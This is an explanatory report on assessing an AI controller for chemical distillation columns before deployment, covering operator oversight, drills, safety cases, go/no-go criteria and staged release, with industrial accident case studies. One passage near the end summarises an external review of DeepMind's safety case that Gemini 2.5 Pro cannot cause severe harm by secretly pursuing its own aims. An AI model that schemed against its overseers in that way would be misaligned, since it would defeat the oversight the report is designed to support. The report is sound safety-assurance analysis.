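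Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 participants on the same simulator and reported that AI support lowered their perceived workload and improved their awareness of the plant. They also cite an experiment with 32 graduate students diagnosing faults in a simulated nuclear plant, in which a support system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. But *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, which tested similar AI support, warns that awareness may decrease as operators come to depend on the system's guidance.

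Both findings can be true. An AI that points to the failing part of the plant helps an operator understand the current fault. But over months, an operator who always waits for that pointer may stop building a mental picture of the plant. A single session with students is too short to show this effect.

None of the four groups in the formaldehyde experiment was set up to receive wrong advice, so the results are evidence of how AI can help when it works. They do not show how often operators would catch the AI's errors, which the gate team needs to know. To find out, the team can run a similar experiment with its own crews and include some wrong recommendations.

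HSE is looking into the longer-term effects through its ThinkSHARP project, which studies cognitive offloading (leaving thinking to a tool) in major-hazard and infrastructure industries. HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to complete a ten-minute survey by 17 April 2026 and to volunteer for interviews. HSE does not appear to have published any findings from the project yet. The survey should show how people use AI in safety work and what worries them, but measuring whether they still notice the AI's errors would take an experiment.

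### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Suppliers may offer explanations of the AI's decisions as a remedy. The column AI might display "steam raised because the top temperature is low" beside a new setting. This would help an operator who can check the temperature on another instrument. But if the AI's only temperature sensor reads too low, the explanation will be consistent with the wrong setting and may make it more convincing.

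The research described so far is inconclusive. The AI in the formaldehyde experiment described consequences and gave instructions as well as early warning, so nobody can tell which of these made participants faster. Adelard recommend research into how operators can detect AI errors "beyond explainability".

Knowing when an AI tends to fail may be more useful than an explanation of each output. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, who found that teams performed better when people understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate. For the columns, that could mean showing operators past cases where a dirty condenser or faulty sensor misled the AI.

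A team can test explanations by giving operators the same recommendations with and without them. The results might look like this for 100 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong:

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Correct decisions in total | 84% | 86% |

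In this invented case, explanations raise overall accuracy but reduce the share of errors caught from 60% to 40%. A supplier who reported only overall accuracy would present the explanations as an improvement.

### Approving each action or supervising the system

A person can oversee an AI by approving each action before it takes effect, or by supervising the AI while it acts and stepping in when necessary. Adelard think prior approval is the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, but warn that it may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data.

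In their first experiment, Watkins and colleagues tested two ways of overseeing automation on 45 students who had never operated a nuclear plant. Each student worked through two simulated emergencies with scripted automation that was about 90% reliable. In one, the student had to accept or override every step. In the other, the automation went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time.

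Students responded in 7.31 seconds on average under supervision and 8.76 seconds with approval. Supervision also made them feel more rushed, perhaps because they had to keep track of the time left to object. Their trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers measured performance by reaction time, so the faster responses do not show that students caught more of the automation's errors.

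A simple time budget shows when approval is impossible. It can work only if

decisions per hour × time to check each ≤ time the operator has for checking in an hour.

Suppose the column AI sets the steam once a minute on each of the three columns, or 180 times an hour. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking one hour's settings would take an operator 90 minutes. Even at the students' 8.76 seconds per step, approvals would take 26 minutes of each hour and leave little time to compare instruments. The operator would probably end up clicking "accept" without a proper check. If the AI instead recommended one setting per column for a 12-hour shift, the operator would have three decisions to make and could examine each one properly.

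Supervision needs a different calculation. It can work only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the plant to respond ≤ time from the first warning to harm.

The high-pressure alarm on each column sounds at 4.4 bar, and the operators have to stop the pressure rising before the trip acts at 5.0 bar. The pressure can rise by 0.1 bar a minute after a partial loss of cooling and by 0.3 bar a minute after a total loss.

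| Minutes | Partial loss of cooling | Total loss of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Available between alarm and trip | 6 | 2 |
| Notice the alarm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagnose the problem | 2 | 2 |
| Cut the steam by hand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pressure stops rising | 1 | 1 |
| Left over | 2 | −2 |

Operators can deal with a partial loss of cooling if nothing delays them by more than two minutes. After a total loss, the trip will act before they have finished. Lowering the alarm to 4.1 bar would give them only three minutes, one less than they need, and would probably cause many false alarms because the columns normally run at 4.0 bar. The company therefore cannot count on the operators as a safeguard against a total loss, however well they perform in drills.

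Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about failures that develop within seconds. The response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible, nobody should build the process unless the consequences of failure are acceptable.

### Switching the AI off and running without it

An operator with enough time to switch the AI off may still hesitate, because doing so wastes steam and a manager may ask about it the next morning. The team can check the operator's authority by reading the written rule, asking several operators what they think it allows, and reviewing what happened after earlier overrides. If the rule permits an override but the last two people who overrode the AI had to defend themselves at a production meeting, operators have little authority in practice.

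Operators can also override a system too readily. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. A log of overrides helps the team find out whether operators have good reasons for them.

After operators switch the AI off, they have to choose the steam flows themselves. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators bring a process to a new level with few, smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a year may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

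Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been watching an AI and must take over at once doesn't have that time to prepare.

She suggests giving operators manual control for a short time in each shift, or simulator practice where this is impractical. On the columns, the company could switch the AI off for one 12-hour shift in every 14. The company would lose about 7% of the steam savings, but the crews would get real practice. The shift without AI would have to rotate so that every crew gets a turn.

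Operators need more practice as the AI improves. A system that fails once a month gives them regular experience of taking over, but most operators will get none from a system that fails every five years. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Early results may also look better than later ones, because the first people to supervise the AI still have the skills they learned by running the plant themselves, which their successors will lack.

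### The Boeing 737 MAX

The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of basing a safety case on an assumed human response. An automatic function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS was conventional software rather than AI, but its approval also depended on people correcting its errors.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). In both, a single failed sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, which repeatedly pushed the nose down (Fortune, 2020).

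Boeing had expected pilots to deal with such a malfunction, although most did not know MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not give this finding to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States.

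Boeing therefore already had evidence against the assumption. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the assumed four-second response was one reason for placing the failure in the less severe "major" category. Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it act in more flight conditions, but did not repeat the safety assessments for the updated version.

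Aerospace America reports that Boeing also failed to test how pilots would respond amid all the other warnings a real failure would set off. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the pilots' responses in the two accidents did not match the assumptions behind the hazard assessment. It also found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

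A gate team can apply this to the columns by measuring how long diagnosis takes with every alarm that a cooling failure would trigger, since the two minutes allowed for it are an assumption. The team should record all the results, including the slow ones. If engineers later allow the AI to raise the steam faster, the pressure may also rise faster, and the team has to repeat the measurement.

### Drills on the columns

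The company tests its crews on a simulator of the columns. The crews come for routine practice and do not know whether or when the AI will fail. In each drill, the cooling partly fails while the AI keeps the steam high. A crew succeeds if it cuts the steam, without prompting, before the pressure reaches 5.0 bar. The gate team sets this definition of success before the first drill.

To credit the operators with a PFD of 0.1, the company must show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than one failure in ten. If they missed exactly one in ten, the chance of 29 successes in 29 independent drills would be

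0.9²⁹ = 0.047,

which is just below 5%. With 28 drills the chance would be 5.2%, so 29 is the smallest number that is enough.

Even crews who really miss only 2% of failures would have just a 56% chance of passing this test. The company could instead plan for 46 drills with at most one miss, or 61 with at most two.

The company runs 30 drills, and the crews fail four of them (13%). The true failure rate could be as high as 28% at the same level of confidence. The gate team refuses the credit, so the budget stays at 0.2 excursions per column-year.

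Crews who miss one failure in ten on average would still miss four or more of 30 about 35% of the time, so the result does not prove that these crews are worse than the target. But the company has to show that a safeguard works before relying on it, and these drills do not show that.

The sponsors might ask for partial credit, using the 28% instead of 10%. The budget would then be

0.00001 ÷ (0.00005 × 0.28) = 0.7 excursions per column-year.

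The shadow year supports only a rate of at most 1.0, so even this concession would not bring the AI within its budget.

The misses can show the company what to fix. If crews silenced the pressure alarm along with a dozen others, the company needs better alarm filtering. If they blamed a sensor, a second pressure reading on the same screen might help. After a real change, the company can run a new set of 29 drills. If it changes nothing, it has to keep counting the four misses and would need another 59 drills without a miss.

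Repeating the set until the crew passes once would be misleading, because crews who miss one failure in ten have about a 5% chance of passing each set of 29 but a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten sets.

### How far drills represent real shifts

Operators in a simulator drill know that something may go wrong. On a real night shift, the same operator may be ten hours into the work, talking to a contractor, and used to months of good performance from the AI. Drills therefore probably make operators look more reliable than they are on shift, although an unfamiliar simulator screen can slow a crew down and make them look less reliable.

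The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent. If five crews each do six drills, later drills may go better because the crews have learned what to expect. One weak crew could also account for most of the misses. If one crew had all four, it failed four of its six drills, and the plant would be poorly protected on one shift in five despite an average failure rate of only 13%.

Drills cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies for such cases, for example by simulating faults that the trainer knows about but the operators don't. The team can keep some of these faults out of training and use them in the go/no-go check. Handling them would be better evidence that the crew can deal with unfamiliar faults than handling another familiar loss of cooling, though it would not prove that the crew could handle any fault.

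The company could also introduce errors in the live plant, but deliberately raising the steam would create the hazard the test is meant to prevent. Bainbridge also warns against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they will stop trusting it. A safer test is to sound the pressure alarm at an unexpected time, without changing the steam, and record how long the operator takes to open the right screen. Supervisors would have to stand ready to restore the steam if the operator cut it.

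The team can use control-system logs to compare the drills with normal work. Amazu and colleagues studied logs of alarm acknowledgements, response times and opened screens because a plant can collect them without attaching sensors to its operators. If operators open the column's screen within 20 seconds of an alarm in the simulator but take 90 seconds on real night shifts, the team should add the extra 70 seconds to its time budget. After a partial loss of cooling, that would cut the crew's margin from two minutes to 50 seconds.

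## Making the go/no-go decision

The gate team now has results from a year of shadow operation, tests of the safeguards, and 30 crew drills, four of which the crews failed. Someone has to decide from these results whether to approve the start. How they combine the evidence matters, because some methods can hide a single finding that should stop the project.

### Checklists, weighted scores and safety cases

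A checklist consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "Has a technician tested the high-pressure trip in the past year?" It is quick to use, and a single "no" can stop the start-up. But it doesn't show why its questions are enough. A checklist written for conventional controllers would probably not include a question about retraining, so a retrained AI could pass every item.

With a weighted score, reviewers mark each area out of 100 and give the more important areas more weight. Suppose the company sets a pass mark of 80 for the column AI, and the reviewers find that the limiter shares its pressure sensor with the trip.

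| Area | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 30% | 98 | 29.4 |
| Cyber security | 20% | 90 | 18.0 |
| Documentation | 20% | 95 | 19.0 |
| Steam saved | 20% | 90 | 18.0 |
| Independence of the limiter | 10% | 0 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **84.4** |

One stuck sensor could disable two safeguards at once and kill someone, but the AI still passes because its steam savings offset that risk in the assessment.

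Giving the limiter more weight would only partly solve the problem. With a pass mark of 80, a failure in one area can block approval by itself only if that area's weight is above 20%. Since the weights add up to 100%, at most four areas can have that much weight, and a plant may have more than four that are essential.

More elaborate calculations can go wrong in the same way. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. In six of them, strong evidence for one claim could mask missing or contrary evidence. In one example with 21 hazards, the result depended mostly on how the hazards were grouped. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with very bad evidence, the calculated support for the system's safety fell only from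 0.80 to 0.77. When they then counted 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the figure dropped to 0.08.

These examples show that the methods can mislead, but not how often they would do so in practice. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on those who propose the methods, and found no strong evidence that any was reliable enough for deployment decisions.

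A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces its form to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated a claim from the data behind it, the reason the data support it, and the circumstances in which it might be false. For the columns, these could be:

- **Claim:** with the limiter in service, the AI causes a fatal fire at most once in 100,000 column-years.
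- **Data:** the shadow year and the test records for the limiter, trip and relief valve.
- **Reason:** a fire needs an excursion and the failure of all three safeguards, so the team can multiply the excursion frequency by the three PFDs.
- **Exception:** the multiplication is wrong if one fault can disable two safeguards.

The shared sensor removes the reason for believing the claim without proving it false, which Hawkins calls an undercutting challenge. A weighted score can't represent this well, because it records how good each item is but not how the items depend on one another.

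A plant can use all three methods for different jobs. The safety case helps the team work out which conditions are essential, a checklist helps them confirm on the day that those conditions are met, and a score can help the company choose between products that meet them all.

### Conditions that block start-up

The column AI may start only if the answer to every one of these questions is yes:

1. Does the application fix one version, one task, one level of authority and one operating envelope?
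2. Has the team resolved every finding from the hazard study that cannot wait until after start-up?
3. Is the highest accident frequency consistent with the evidence within the company's limit?
4. Has someone tested each safeguard in that calculation and shown that it is independent of the AI and of the other safeguards?
5. Does the fallback take over safely from the worst state in which the AI may leave a column?
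6. Can every shift switch the AI off and run the columns without it?
7. Has the plant completed the start-up reviews that the law requires?

"We don't know" counts as no, and an excellent answer to one question cannot make up for a "no" to another. The crews' drill results earned them no credit as a safeguard, but Question 6 still matters because somebody has to run the columns whenever the AI is off.

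The US Department of Energy (DOE) has used a similar rule for its nuclear facilities. Under *Grant Approval to Start or Restart Operations*, an official gives permission only after confirming that the contractor has resolved all "prestart findings".

The team should set the go/no-go criteria before it sees the results. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, did this for an analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. An AI-written program that defined the spar's shape passed all 23 automatic checks and went forward. The calculated stresses also looked good, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation grid would give the same values, so Tan referred those criteria to engineering judgement instead of counting them as passed. It would have been tempting to accept the good numbers if the criteria had still been open. This was one case run by its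 author, so it is evidence that engineers can follow such a rule, but not that the rule prevents accidents.

A rule that lets any item block start-up can also cause needless delays. If a missing page in a manual blocks start-up just as a missing safety trip does, managers will look for ways around the whole list. The list should therefore include only conditions whose absence could contribute to a serious accident or make the evidence unusable. Minor faults, such as the missing page, can go on an ordinary repair list.

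### The decision on the columns

The shadow year supports a rate of at most 1.0 dangerous excursion per column-year. The company tolerates a fatal fire from this cause at most once in 100,000 column-years.

| Safeguards | Highest accident frequency per column-year | Compared with the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip and relief valve | 1.0 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000 | Five times the limit | No-go |
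| Trip, relief valve and independent limiter | 1.0 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000005, or 5 in 1,000,000 | Half the limit | Conditional go |
| Trip, relief valve and limiter that shares the trip's sensor | 1.0 × 0.0023 × 0.01 = 0.000023, or 2.3 in 100,000 | More than twice the limit | No-go |

With only the trip and the relief valve, the decision is no-go because the company has not shown that the AI is safe enough, though it may be. The company then gives the limiter its own sensor, power supply, logic and valve, and the limiter passes 30 varied tests. The decision changes to a conditional go, which holds only while the limiter stays in service and independent.

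The decision would be reversed if the limiter and the trip shared a pressure sensor. The company gives such a limiter no credit, so the figure would return to 5 in 100,000, and even the partial credit in the table would leave it above the limit. A technician could create this problem after start-up by connecting the limiter to the trip's sensor while the limiter's own sensor was being repaired. The AI would still save steam, so nobody would notice the change from its performance.

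The approved arrangement has a margin of two, which would cover a simulation that misses one excursion in five. If excursions affected all three columns together, the bound would be 3.0 and the accident frequency could be 1.5 in 100,000, which the margin would not cover. A year without excursions cannot show whether they would come singly or together. The team assumes they are independent because it has separately simulated the shared causes it knows about, such as hot weather and unusual feeds. It records this assumption in the safety case so that anyone who finds another shared cause knows the decision depends on excursions being independent.

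Once the risk is within the limit, the ALARP test still requires the company to consider whether reducing it further is worth the cost. If the company values a fatal fire at £20 million, the remaining risk on three columns costs at most £300 a year, or £6,000 over twenty years. A £2,000 cooling-water sensor that halved this risk would be worth fitting, but a £1 million redesign would not.

### What a conditional go must state

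| Item | Entry for the column AI |
|---|---|
| Limits | The approved version may set the steam during steady running, with the limiter, trip and relief valve in service |
| Duration | 12 months, after which permission ends unless the manager renews it |
| Owner | The operations superintendent, by name, who checks the conditions every week and can switch the AI off |
| Triggers for withdrawal | An excursion on any column; a failed safeguard test; a part shared between safeguards; any change to the model; a newly found cause that could affect several columns |

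A temporary permission without an end date can become permanent because nobody reviews it. One person should be responsible for it, since two departments sharing the job may each assume the other is checking.

A trigger should be an event that everyone can agree has happened, such as the limiter failing a test. With a vague trigger like "the AI's performance deteriorates significantly", people could debate whether it has been met while the AI keeps running. When a trigger occurs, the columns return to the conventional controller until the manager makes a new decision. One excursion would not prove that the AI exceeds its budget, but all three columns run the same model, so the cause could already be present on the other two.

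Some triggers depend on information from outside the plant. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers may make model updates that the owner doesn't control. This is unlikely for the column AI, which has no internet connection. For a language model on a supplier's server, the trigger works only if the supplier has to announce every change before making it.

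The conditions for approval must hold from the moment the AI starts. If the company has only promised to fit a separate sensor within three months, then until it does, the plant lacks the safeguard that justified the approval.

### Who should decide

The plant manager accountable for the columns should make the decision, because the manager can stop the project or pay for another sensor and will have to answer for an accident. If a committee voted instead, no member would clearly be responsible. But a manager whose bonus depends on energy savings has a reason to approve the AI, so other people have to test the argument first.

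Reviewers should come from outside the project and have nothing to gain from an early start. If they believe a mandatory condition is not met and the manager disagrees, a senior engineer outside the plant's production management should settle the question in writing. The manager can still refuse an AI that the reviewers would accept.

Reviewers also need to arrive after the project team has finished. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010), since replaced, describes the reviews as independent verification, not as a tool for managers to achieve readiness. Reviewers who draw up the project's list of unfinished work are partly checking their own plan when they return. In its current order, DOE asks contractors to give at least 90 days' notice of a review, which makes a hurried review less likely.

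*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved in checking an AI developer's argument. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found counterexamples, such as the faulty code that the trading firm Knight Capital installed in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, although nobody had hidden anything.

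The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. They recommend giving reviewers a statement of the decision to be made, a description of the system and its surroundings, and the period for which the argument is valid. For the columns, the description should include the wiring diagrams, because someone who receives only test results is unlikely to discover a shared sensor.

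Operators should be consulted because they know how the plant runs in practice. An operator may know, for example, that crews silence a certain alarm every night. One operator from each shift could attend the review and record objections, which the manager must answer in writing. Operators should not have to approve the AI, since a manager could pressure them and later blame them for the result.

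The vendor should supply evidence and take no part in the decision. It knows the model best, and the team needs its test results and list of known failures. But a vendor that wants to sell the AI is badly placed to judge whether the argument for deploying it is good enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case for one's own system as an example of motivated reasoning.

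The loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, shows what can happen when the manufacturer writes the safety case without the operators. Leaking fuel caught fire during a flight over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers had spent four years on the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

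### Texas City: a start-up without its review

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. Explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), nobody carried out the safety review that BP's policy required before the start-up.

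The refinery had applied this policy for two years, although the document was still marked "For Comment". A technical team was supposed to check the alarms, instruments, procedures and training, and confirm that everyone without a role in the start-up had left the area. Senior managers then had to sign. But the process safety coordinator for that part of the refinery did not know the policy applied to this start-up.

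People at the refinery knew about several of the problems that a review should have caught. Operators had reported that the instrument measuring the tower's liquid level needed repair, but supervisors decided there was too little time and planned to repair it after the start-up. A pressure control valve had not moved when operators tried it, yet a supervisor signed that all the control valves worked. The day before the explosion, technicians were checking critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up, then initialled the checks as complete.

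During the start-up, operators pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the faulty instrument showed 7.9 feet. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed. Relief valves sent the liquid to an old vent stack, which released it into the open air, and the vapour exploded at 1:20 p.m. All those killed were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some of which stood only 121 feet from the base of the stack.

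A proper review would have given BP a chance to move the contractors and repair the instrument, but it might not have prevented the accident. CSB also found a "check the box" mentality, in which staff ticked off requirements they had not met. Some had initialled alarm checks that nobody had finished, and they might have signed the review in the same way.

Time pressure played a part in another fatal start-up three years later. CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) covers the accident, which killed two people and injured eight at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia. This case is closer to the column AI because the plant had just installed completely different computer controls (CSB, 2009). CSB found that pressure to resume production led the company to start up before it had completed the safety review, equipment checks and computer calibration.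 The operators had not finished their training on the new system.

The company with the columns has an advantage over both plants, which could not resume production until the units restarted. It can keep running its columns on the conventional controller, so the only loss from a delay is the steam that the AI would have saved. It would lose this advantage if it removed the old controller before the decision. The company can further reduce the pressure to go ahead by setting the start date after the review and by not tying the vendor's payment or anyone's bonus to that date.

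### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Even a team with plenty of time may see only the evidence it hopes to find. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Writing the case late makes the problem worse, because once a company has bought an AI and trained its crews, evidence against it is unwelcome and expensive to act on.

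Hawkins wants people writing an argument to challenge each claim as they write it, before they build further claims on it. They can answer a serious challenge in five ways: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, add evidence where confidence is weak, require a check during operation, or monitor for signs that the challenge is coming true. In Hawkins's example, the listed hazards of an insulin pump were blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. When the writers looked for challenges, they found from earlier pumps that patients could also be allergic to the materials, so they added this hazard.

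An independent review follows, but the search for faults should start earlier. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) observes that outside reviewers usually take part only occasionally, mostly towards the end. It recommends recording every objection with its answer, and writing a counter-case that argues for the opposite conclusion. On the columns, someone assigned to argue that the limiter and the trip will fail together would have a good reason to trace their wires. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such objections so that reviewers can compare and track them.

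There is little evidence for these remedies. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified example, and Gohar and colleagues demonstrate theirs in two case studies, but neither shows that the method improves decisions. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind writers that they are managing a risk and should not assume safety. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

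### Whether good test results are enough

Feakins and colleagues argue that in any safety-critical industry, testing a system at deployment is insufficient without considering earlier decisions and processes. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not because the aircraft do not crash in tests. Their criticism is aimed at developers of the most advanced general AI models, but it also applies to the columns, because most of the numbers in the decision depend on people continuing to do their work.

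For example, if technicians signed for a yearly trip test they had not done, the trip's PFD would double. The highest accident frequency would then rise from 5 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, which would use up the whole margin. The limiter's PFD is valid only if nobody rewires it, and the excursion rate is valid only if nobody changes the model. A successful test before start-up cannot show that these conditions will continue to hold, so the team also needs evidence about how the company maintains its equipment and controls changes.

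Critics object that collecting such evidence can become a ritual. Haddon-Cave describes a culture of "paper safety" in which thick, expensive documents gave people false confidence. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls a similar problem a "Paperwork Culture", where employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the belief that companies always write them at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

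The objection is strongest when nobody compares the documents with the plant. Haddon-Cave quotes a witness at a British rail inquiry who complained that auditors chased paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. A gate team can do better with a small sample. It could pick ten signed trip tests at random and look in the control system's log to see whether the steam valve actually closed each time. If a fifth of all the signed tests never took place, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

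1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

If only one test in 20 was false, the chance would be 40%, so a clean sample can rule out a widespread habit more easily than an occasional lapse. A single false signature should block the start-up until someone has retested all three trips.

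## Releasing in stages and repeating the check after changes

The conditional go for the columns covers one version of the AI on a plant in a known state. Within a year the condensers will be dirtier, a technician may have replaced a sensor, and the supplier may offer a better version of the AI. The evidence comes from testing the AI and the plant as they were, so it becomes weaker as they change, even if everyone keeps to the conditions.

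The AI never moved a valve in shadow operation, so on the first day of live operation nobody knows how it will behave over several weeks on a column that responds to it. The company can find out at lower risk by giving the AI its authority in stages.

### Three stages of authority

The figures in this plan for the columns are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Advisory mode | Closed loop, narrow limits | Closed loop, wider limits |
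|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Recommend a steam setting for each column every 15 minutes | Move the steam up to 0.5 tonnes an hour either side of the operators' setting, under supervision | Use the whole range the limiter allows |
| Entry criteria | Conditional go in force; every crew trained | Advisory results reviewed; off switch tested on every shift | New gate decision when the permission comes up for renewal |
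| Minimum duration | 3 months | 9 months: column 1 alone for 3, then all three for 6 | 12 months, then another renewal |
| Needed for the next step | No dangerous recommendation; pressure within 0.1 bar of the prediction after each accepted change | No excursion; a known cause for every pressure alarm | No further step |
| Forces a step back | A dangerous recommendation: back to shadow operation | Drift: back to advisory mode. Excursion or failed safeguard: conventional controller | Drift: back to narrow limits. Excursion or failed safeguard: conventional controller |

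In advisory mode, operators receive 12 recommendations an hour, which take six minutes to check at 30 seconds each. Three months produce about 26,000 recommendations, but most will closely resemble the one before. The plan should therefore also list events that have to occur, such as ten feed changes and a week of hot weather, and extend the stage if they don't. A high acceptance rate is a poor reason to move to the next stage, because operators may be accepting recommendations without checking them.

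The narrow stage gives 0.25 column-years on column 1 alone and 1.5 on all three, for a total of 1.75. If no excursion occurs, the upper bound on the excursion rate is 3 ÷ 1.75 = 1.7 per column-year, just within the 2 that the independent limiter allows. This is stronger evidence than the same period of shadow operation because the AI's settings act on real columns. But it applies only to the narrow limits. Widening them needs a new decision because it lets the AI reach settings that nobody has tried on the plant.

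Returning to an earlier stage should be easier than advancing to the next one. Any operator on shift should be able to return a column to the conventional controller, but only the plant manager should be able to widen the AI's limits.

### A reinforcement-learning controller at ENEOS Materials

A Japanese chemical company, now called ENEOS Materials, has taken an AI through similar stages on a real distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers had not managed to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. In August 2020 the plant and Yokogawa, a control systems supplier, began a project to train a controller by reinforcement learning.

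The published accounts come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. No regulator or independent researcher appears to have published an evaluation.

According to Control Global's sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the team trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers reviewed its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain an action or see an energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI controlled the valves directly only after these steps, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks in service.

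The first closed-loop test ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody had to take over during that time, and the column made no off-specification product. After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for about a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023 and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. Control Global reported from an ENEOS manager's talk that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

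The 35 days are weak evidence of reliability. By the 3/T rule, they are compatible with up to 31 takeovers a year. Four years without a problem would be much stronger evidence, with an upper bound of 0.75 problems a year, but only if the same version ran throughout and somebody defined a "problem" in advance.

The companies' accounts differ on whether the model changed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's later case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that a new version with "even higher stability" started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or "same model" may mean the same design with new settings. If the version changed in April, the 35-day test results apply to the earlier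 version.

According to the case study, operators also phoned a manager during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The advisory period had evidently not prepared them for everything the AI would do. The plant let operators stop it, but an operator who phones for permission may act too late in an emergency.

Yokogawa has since deployed several such controllers together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they run the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) described three phases, each extending the AI's control to more of the unit, and reported 10% to 15% reductions in the use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The company did not report how long the phases lasted or what limits applied to the AI, so other plants cannot use this case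 to judge how quickly to extend an AI's control.

### Collisions involving driverless haul trucks

Driverless trucks in mines have a longer record, and government inspectors have investigated some of their accidents, but the figures for their use come from the companies. Burton (Reuters, 2019) gives Fortescue's figure of more than 24.7 million kilometres travelled since 2012. In The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026), the supplier Epiroc and the mine owner Hancock report that 78 converted trucks have moved over 500 million tonnes at the Roy Hill mine in Australia. These totals do not give an accident rate because the companies do not report collision counts with them.

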